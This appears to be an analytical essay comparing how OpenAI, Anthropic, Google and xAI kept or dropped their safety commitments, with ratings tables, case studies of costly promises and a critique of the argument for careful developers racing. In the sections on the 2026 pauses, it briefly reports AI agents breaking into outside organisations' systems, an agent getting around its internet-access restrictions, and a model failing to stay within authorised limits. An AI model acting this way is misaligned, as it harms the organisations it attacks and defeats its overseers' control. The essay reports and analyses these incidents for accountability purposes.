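The table shows every company that appears in at least two of the three assessments. Google's result for the White House commitments covers the whole company, while the other two are for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

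| Company | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |

The rankings are similar. For the eight companies with scores in both the first two columns, the rankings have a correlation of 0.86. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three assessments. Their order hardly matters, since they are one point out of 30 apart on the White House commitments and one percentage point apart on their frameworks.

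This agreement would be more convincing if the assessments used independent evidence, but all three rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves. To assess safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so those two assessments were likely to agree. The similar rankings are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about safety than most of their rivals, but weaker evidence that the two companies are safer.

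Ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind disagree. Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind on safety frameworks but well below it in the index. AI Lab Watch, a website that also rated developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's more often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The broader ratings also count safety research and reports on individual models. The framework scores are therefore more useful for holding a company to its word, and the broader ratings for finding out how much safety work it publishes.

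Outside auditors would need access to a company's internal records, and the freedom to publish what they found, to tell whether its practices are as good as its documents. None of the twelve companies had promised in its framework not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

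## What AI developers did when a commitment became costly

A company can easily keep a promise that requires only what it would have done anyway. We learn more when keeping a promise means losing money, time or control. For each case, we ask what the company promised, what it would have lost by keeping the promise, what it did, and how it explained itself.

### OpenAI's nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and wrote in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It soon wanted more money for computing power than donors were likely to give. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, put the nonprofit's board in charge of it, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

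Below the cap, investors gained as much from an extra dollar of profit as they would have in any other company. The cap would restrain them only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which is also when it would be most expensive to keep.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors' legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, so they could do this even if investors lost everything. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and a planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

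OpenAI's summary of an outside law firm's review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about the safety of its products. Several witnesses at a later trial, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. It would therefore be a mistake to describe the board as having chosen safety and lost. Whatever their reasons, the directors had the legal power to remove a chief executive but couldn't make the removal last, because the staff could take the business elsewhere.

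In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work but would no longer be in control. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise the capital its goals required, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Three months later, in a post about a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". It promised the nonprofit a significant stake and a crucial part in the work, but not control, so OpenAI could have kept these promises and still carried out the December plan.

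OpenAI couldn't decide this alone, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states. In May 2025, after talks with both, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Under agreements reached that October, the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. Those directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions and considers the rule on safety decisions the most important.

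These terms go well beyond what the law requires of a public benefit corporation. Their weakness is that they let much the same people sit on both boards. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the condition that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also be directors of the company. The others can sit on both boards, and so oversee themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The nearest example may be the dismissal of Altman, which was reversed after five days.

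OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. In its place, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Hypothetically, if investors had put in $10 billion with a cap of 100 times their investment, they could have received up to $1 trillion.

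| Total eventually paid out | Foundation's share under the cap | Foundation's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

In this example, the foundation does better with the stake only if the total is below about $1.35 trillion. The real caps varied between investors, and the foundation also got the right to extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Even so, OpenAI had designed the cap for a future in which AI made a few investors extremely rich, and gave it up when that future had started to look possible.

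Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning a shared plan to stay a nonprofit. Altman accused Musk of trying to help his own AI company. After a three-week trial in May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and he said he would appeal. OpenAI won because of the deadline, so the verdict is not evidence of whether it betrayed its original mission.

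### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Computing power was the company's scarcest resource, and chips the team was using couldn't be used to train or run products.

Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company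 had a lot more to do.

This promise looked more precise than most in this section because it named an amount, a purpose and a period. But nobody outside OpenAI could see how much computing power the company had, how it divided that power, or which projects it counted as alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend). The promise also set no penalty for breaking it. The four years end in mid-2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on course, and outsiders could not check.

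The pledge should also have taken up a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power over time, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. If that was 1,000 units, the team's share was 200, which would have been 2% of the total once the company had 10,000 units. If Fortune's sources are right, OpenAI failed to keep the pledge in its first year, when it would have required the largest share, and then disbanded the team that was best placed to complain.

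### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to solve the problem of control with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees own no shares in the company but choose some of its directors, and their choices were due to become a majority of the board. The founders and investors therefore gave up some control, which Anthropic justified as a way to balance the public interest against profit.

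The company has kept its commitment to appoint directors through the trust, but this required little sacrifice. The real test would come if those directors wanted to stop a profitable release and the investors objected. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees could end up in the same position as OpenAI's board in 2023.

Anthropic made its other well-known promise in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023. It said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. If it paused, it could lose customers, staff and its place among the leading developers.

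The policy did sometimes bind the company. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections that the policy required. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had made the policy slightly easier to meet by narrowing the required security standard. The company no longer had to protect the model's weights against some insiders who already had access to the systems that handle them.

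Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now hold back a model for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be less safe. It also said that the regulation and industry agreement it had hoped for in 2023 hadn't arrived.

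The argument has some merit, because a pause that only hands the lead to a more reckless rival helps nobody. But it was already obvious in 2023 that Anthropic had rivals, and a promise to pause only when nobody is close behind would rarely apply when developers are racing each other. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

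Anthropic's record is mixed on the signs that help to distinguish revision from retreat. It explained its reasons at length, and it added regular risk reports and published roadmaps for its safety work, which outsiders can check more easily than the old thresholds. However, it gave no notice, and a duty to publish reports doesn't replace a duty to stop. The timing also counts against the company, because it removed the promise when the promise was about to matter. It had acknowledged that it was getting harder to show that its newest models were below the next danger thresholds.

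### The Pentagon contract

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different promise, although doing so hurt the company. Its usage rules prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The US Department of Defense, which had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

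Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could also stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours and said the deal contained similar limits.

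Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million, or 1.4% of its annualised revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The label threatened far more revenue, because large companies with defence contracts are also large buyers of AI. Anthropic knew before the deadline that it was being threatened with the label, and could have avoided it by signing.

The refusal also had commercial benefits. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and researchers who might have resigned over autonomous weapons had a reason to stay. But a company that cared only about money could not easily have predicted that these gains would outweigh the damage from a public fight with its own government. This is the strongest evidence here that a stated value changed what a developer did. It doesn't show whether the refusal protected anyone, since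 the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

Neither Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon nor its handling of the pause pledge is enough on its own to show whether the company is principled or opportunistic, because keeping the two promises carried different risks. By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic risked losing some customers. A long pause might have ended its position as a frontier developer, which the company regards as its means of doing good.

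### Google's weapons pledge and a late report

Google made its best-known promise about AI under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google said it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

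At first Google kept the pledge at some cost. Later in 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked certifications for parts of the work, so it might not have won anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed the bans, including the one on weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together on goals that included national security. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law. Under the old ban, a reader could check whether Google had built a weapon, but would now struggle to judge whether its oversight was appropriate. There is a reasonable case for helping a democracy defend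 itself, and many people think the original ban was wrong. But Google replaced a clear limit with a vague one when it could have explained which weapons work it now considered acceptable.

A month later Google seemed to break a promise that was much easier to keep. It had committed to publishing safety reports for significant new models, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a short report about three weeks after the release. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its word. Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it was honouring its commitments.

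The dispute is over whether making an experimental model available counts as releasing it. If Google promised to inform people before they used a model, it broke its promise, since an experimental model can still give someone dangerous advice. If it promised to publish the report by the time the model left its experimental stage, it did so. Writing the report in time would have taken some staff hours and perhaps a short delay, so the financial cost can't explain the lapse. But even a short delay might have seemed like a big sacrifice to people racing to release a model before their competitors.

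Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI praised Musk for this in its March 2025 post. But according to CNBC, state records show that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit before its mission. The status placed little burden on xAI, but dropping it was even easier than keeping it because xAI didn't announce the change and almost nobody noticed for more than a year.

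### Were the pauses of 2026 only damage control?

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and other work that let its most capable models use tools. It gave no date for resuming. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

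Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses slowed the companies down in an industry where rivals release new models every few weeks. But any company might do the same after an embarrassing accident. A food manufacturer that has just poisoned its customers stops the production line whether or not it cares about them, because it faces lawsuits, regulators and the risk of poisoning more people.

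A company doing damage control is likely to pause when outsiders know about the problem, stop only what it has to, and resume once attention fades. A company that puts safety first is also likely to pause over problems that outsiders don't know about.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of careful developers and 70% of careless ones would pause after an attack that made the news. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so someone who began with a 50% chance that a developer was careful should raise it only to 56% after seeing it pause. If 60% of careful developers but only 15% of careless ones would shelve a model because of private test results, the ratio is 4 and the estimate rises to 80%.

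OpenAI's August pause belongs in the first group. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The pause lasted two weeks, OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout, and it began releasing its new flagship model on 3 September. Anthropic's pause also followed incidents involving outside victims, but Anthropic disclosed those incidents itself.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as damage control, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a product launch. Even so, the decision's likelihood ratio is probably below 4, because by late September senators and regulators were investigating OpenAI, customers were nervous, and the company hoped to go public. If a new model had attacked someone in its first week, the harm to the business could easily have exceeded the cost of a delay. We would learn more from a pause made at a quiet time over a problem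 that no outsider could have discovered.

A developer that pauses out of self-interest can still protect people. If lawsuits and bad publicity reliably make careless developers stop, the public is safer than it would be without that pressure. The motive matters mainly for predicting how companies will act when outsiders can't see them.

### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic. They would have access like an employee's and could publish their main findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes him as saying they could do so "without editorial control". Altman promised to match this with "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company said assessors should have editorial independence.

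Keeping these promises could be expensive, because outsiders might take trade secrets to a rival or publish something alarming before the companies sold shares to the public. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

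Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October. A week later it gave company computers and office space to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They also got roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

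That comes close to the September pledge, but only for METR. Anthropic created three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, started at that level. Anthropic says new evaluators must first learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. This is a plausible reason for limiting access at the start, but a less plausible one for controlling what reviewers may say about what they have seen.

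In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting company that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Auditors in Gujarat were often too lenient on the plants that hired them. Accenture has a reputation to protect and may do honest work, but a critical report from METR would be easier to trust than a favourable one from a business partner.

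OpenAI announced its own scheme on 16 November, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some internal models, training data and monitoring systems that outsiders rarely see. The nonprofit Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, so it did not get the access that Altman promised.

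Transluce's staff were to work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, without payment. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction matters because the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models that weren't on sale. Still, Transluce will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee.

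Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, the six must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. Evaluators who can't talk freely with staff or read their messages can study what the models did, but will find it harder to learn whether managers ignored a warning.

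In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broad survey of the models' bad behaviour, and OpenAI agreed first to a study of its largest training run. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

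OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027. These may well be first steps, but Altman's pledge didn't mention a trial period. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI linking the scheme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September with weaker terms. Judging the scheme by the accord instead of the pledge could make a broken promise look kept.

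OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, who afterwards said they feared the company was retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was reportedly improper sharing of information during outside work on safety. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

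The accord's signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A signatory could meet the first commitment by hiring an auditor, even if it let the auditor see very little.

### The cases side by side

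| Promise | Cost of keeping it | What the company did | How it explained itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | Less freedom to raise money | Kept it in law after two attorneys general stepped in | Needed capital, then agreed that control could stay |
| OpenAI: cap on investors' returns | Less attractive to investors | Dropped it in 2025 | Needed capital |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | Fewer chips for products | Reportedly never provided it | Moved the work to other teams |
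| Anthropic: trust that chooses directors | Less control for investors | Kept it, without a serious public test | Balances profit and public interest |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall short | Could lose its place at the frontier | Dropped it in 2026 | Pausing alone may make the world less safe |
| Anthropic: limits on military use | Contract worth up to $200 million, and a damaging label | Kept them | Unreliable models and a threat to democratic values |
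| Google: no AI for weapons | Military contracts | Kept it at first, dropped it in 2025 | Global competition and national security |
| Google: safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Staff time and a short delay | Published it about three weeks after first release | The release was experimental |
| xAI: public benefit status | Probably little | Dropped it by May 2024 | Made no announcement |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: general promises of safe development | Weeks of training, and a product launch at OpenAI | Paused some work in 2026 | Needed better safeguards |
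| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Risk to trade secrets and reputation | Largely kept it with METR, less so with others | New evaluators need time |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | Risk to trade secrets and reputation | Gave narrower access than promised | No standards exist yet |

The table leaves out promises that companies quietly kept or broke, so we can't use it to calculate how often companies keep their promises. It is more useful for asking what might explain the differences between the cases it lists.

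### What the kept promises share

Legal power made the clearest difference to OpenAI's structure. The company had a strong financial reason to end nonprofit control and proposed doing so, but it needed two officials not to object. They secured the nonprofit's control of the board and the safety committee's powers, though OpenAI still removed the cap on returns. OpenAI might have changed its mind without them, but the order of events makes that less likely. No outside official could block changes to the other promises in the table in advance.

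Publicity did not stop Google from dropping its weapons pledge or Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge. These were among the most famous promises in the industry, and both companies dropped them openly and gave reasons. Publicity seems to work better against quiet neglect. Google published its report after people noticed that it was missing, whereas how OpenAI divided its computing power stayed hidden until former employees talked.

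Employees can enforce a promise where the law doesn't, as Google's did in 2018, but they have their own interests. OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares when the board dismissed Altman, and their threat to leave reversed the most forceful act of nonprofit control in the company's history. Some of them surely thought the board had acted badly, so we can't say how much the money mattered.

What a company must give up to keep a commitment, and what it gains commercially, explain much of the rest. Anthropic has so far given up little because of its trust, and allowing METR employee-like access may reassure customers and governments as well as the public. The pause pledge demanded the greatest sacrifice and offered no compensating benefit, and Anthropic dropped it. But companies can also fail to keep easy commitments, as the late Gemini report shows, and the Pentagon dispute is the only case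 in which a company accepted a large, foreseeable loss without an outsider forcing it to. With so few cases, and several of these factors changing together, nobody can say how much each one contributes.

A court may soon decide whether outsiders can also enforce general assurances about safety. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about its failures.

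No court has ruled on these claims. California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices at issue. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

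If the state wins, developers will have more to lose by describing their safeguards inaccurately, and readers will have more reason to believe those descriptions. But developers could also protect themselves by saying less, so a ruling that punishes false assurances would do more good alongside a law that specifies what they must disclose.

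## Estimating an AI developer's effect on the world

A developer could keep every promise in its safety framework and still leave people worse off, for example by provoking its rivals into releasing dangerous models sooner. To judge whether a developer makes the world better, we have to add up several effects, which may be good or bad.

| Part of the answer | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Direct benefits | What users gain compared with the next-best product |
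| Direct harms | Deaths, crimes and accidents that wouldn't have happened otherwise |
| Rivals' speed | Whether they release models earlier because of this developer |
| Rivals' safety practice | Whether they copy its precautions, or its retreats |
| Law | Which rules it helped to pass, weaken or block |
| Research | Whether others use its findings, and for what |

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). But no developer can take credit for everything its users gain. If Claude disappeared, most of its users would switch to ChatGPT or another rival, so Anthropic's contribution is the difference between Claude and that rival, plus any effect of competition on price and quality.

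The same subtraction applies to harms. Bereaved families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people who then killed themselves. The Future of Life Institute also describes an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Asked about Anthropic's possible role, Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the children died even though the company kept its promise about autonomous weapons. To estimate the system's contribution, we would need to know whether it influenced the choice of target and whether officers would have chosen the same target without it.

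Research can also do both good and harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges a long debate about whether this was "really" safety research, since it also makes money. The technique makes models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which drew more money into the AI race.

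### The argument that careful people should build it

Many people who fear powerful AI have set out to build it. Sam Altman gave a version of their reasoning in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in litigation. He thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The two men co-founded OpenAI that year. In 2021 some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, whose leaders make a similar argument.

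In the newest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend on how people build it, and that a careful company can reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Anthropic would show that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to adopt them. He calls this a "race to the top", and denies that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

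The argument needs five premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI soon, whether or not this developer does.
2. The developer is more careful than whoever would take its place.
3. Working on the most advanced models lets it reduce risks that it couldn't reduce from outside.
4. Careful work can make powerful AI safe.
5. The gains outweigh any harm from speeding up the race.

Whether others would build the technology anyway depends partly on how many developers are close behind the leaders and how quickly they could catch up. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and will be hard to catch. If so, the field might slow considerably without one of them, although its staff and investors could move to the other. Alberto also thinks China is too far behind to overtake Western companies if they slow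 down. That weakens one of Amodei's main reasons for building AI, which is to stop authoritarian states from getting there first. It weakens that reason more as an objection to a delay of a year or two than as an objection to a permanent halt.

Anthropic defended dropping its pause pledge by warning that the least careful developers would set the pace if it alone stopped. It acknowledges in its policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the warning is a plausible but untested forecast.

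The scores and costly decisions already described are evidence of how careful a developer is, but estimating its effect on the world means comparing it with its likely replacement, not its worst rival. Gathering cautious people in one company may leave fewer of them at others. If Anthropic had never existed, for example, some of its safety researchers might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful.

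Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need the largest models because some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods don't work on small models. Researchers could test this by listing the most useful safety findings and asking which ones outsiders could have made if developers had given them access to their models. This reason for building a frontier model becomes weaker as evaluators such as METR get better access.

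The premise that careful work is enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023: existing methods are already largely sufficient, a major scientific effort could prevent catastrophe, or nobody can control systems much more capable than people. If the problem is easy, a careful developer makes the least difference to the risk of catastrophe, because careless developers would probably succeed too. If it is insoluble, a careful company that keeps building adds to the danger, and can help mainly by proving that everyone should stop. The argument is therefore strongest if the problem is hard but solvable. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

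### Does a careful entrant speed up the race?

A new developer can speed up its rivals by competing for their customers, showing what is possible and attracting investors to the industry. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its models from months to days, and that people familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. Both cases suggest that developers move faster when they face competition, and even a careful competitor could have this effect.

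Anthropic's founders had contributed to the pace of AI development that worried them. Several of them worked out the "scaling laws" that showed how predictably models improve with more data and computing power, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. The argument that careful people should build AI also seems to lead more companies to build it. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever started a company devoted to safe superintelligence after he left OpenAI in 2024. Each new company added a competitor, even if its founders were right about the risks of leaving AI to the others.

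At first Anthropic tried to avoid this effect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic showed restraint, but one company's restraint achieved little. Some early supporters say they understood that Anthropic would never push the frontier forward, though employees have disputed that the company promised this. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race.

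Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company has more influence in moving others towards better practices. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He believes its record supports the strategy overall, but he doesn't quantify either effect, which would be difficult for anyone to do.

Another reply is that the harm from speeding up the field depends on when it happens. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. On this view, speeding up the field in its early years did little harm, whereas an extra year or two now would be very valuable. But the early speed also brought the dangerous stage forward. Governments and the public might have used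 the lost years to prepare, even if researchers couldn't have learned much from the models. Someone who thinks preparation is limited mainly by technical research will therefore worry less about past acceleration than someone who thinks it is limited mainly by legislation.

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and for that reason doesn't want AI companies to police themselves. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it could also let the leading companies keep their lead. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI with the early days of genetic engineering, when a 1975 conference helped keep research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of the risks.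 It argues that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may manage.

### Who copied whom?

The best-documented case of one developer influencing others is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for these frameworks and for the laws in California, New York and the European Union that drew on them.

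OpenAI might have published a safety framework even if Anthropic hadn't. METR had helped develop the idea of such frameworks and was promoting it to developers. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI had announced in October that it was working on one. If Anthropic's example brought OpenAI's framework forward by three months, Anthropic deserves credit only for the effects of having it three months earlier.

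Later frameworks had other causes. Several companies that had signed the Seoul pledge, including Meta and Amazon, published their frameworks only days before its deadline in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks that five developers published by mid-2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

Regulation can't explain the whole pattern, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted before any such law existed. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges that the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required, though this is one researcher's view. A good example doesn't seem to be enough either. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which hadn't signed the Seoul pledge, could read Anthropic's policy as easily as OpenAI could, but neither had published a framework by mid-2026. Early imitation, a public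 deadline and later legislation probably all contributed, and the early adopters had a lasting effect mainly by giving legislators a model to work from.

Altman's pledge to admit embedded evaluators is a clearer case of one company copying another without being legally required to. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the pledge as directly mirroring Amodei's proposal. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both under pressure from recent incidents, and OpenAI later granted narrower access than Altman had promised.

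Amodei says that competition for staff strongly pushes AI companies to copy each other's responsible practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them. He doesn't name the practices or the companies. If he did, outsiders could test the claim by checking whether the companies changed their policies soon afterwards and whether something else could explain the change.

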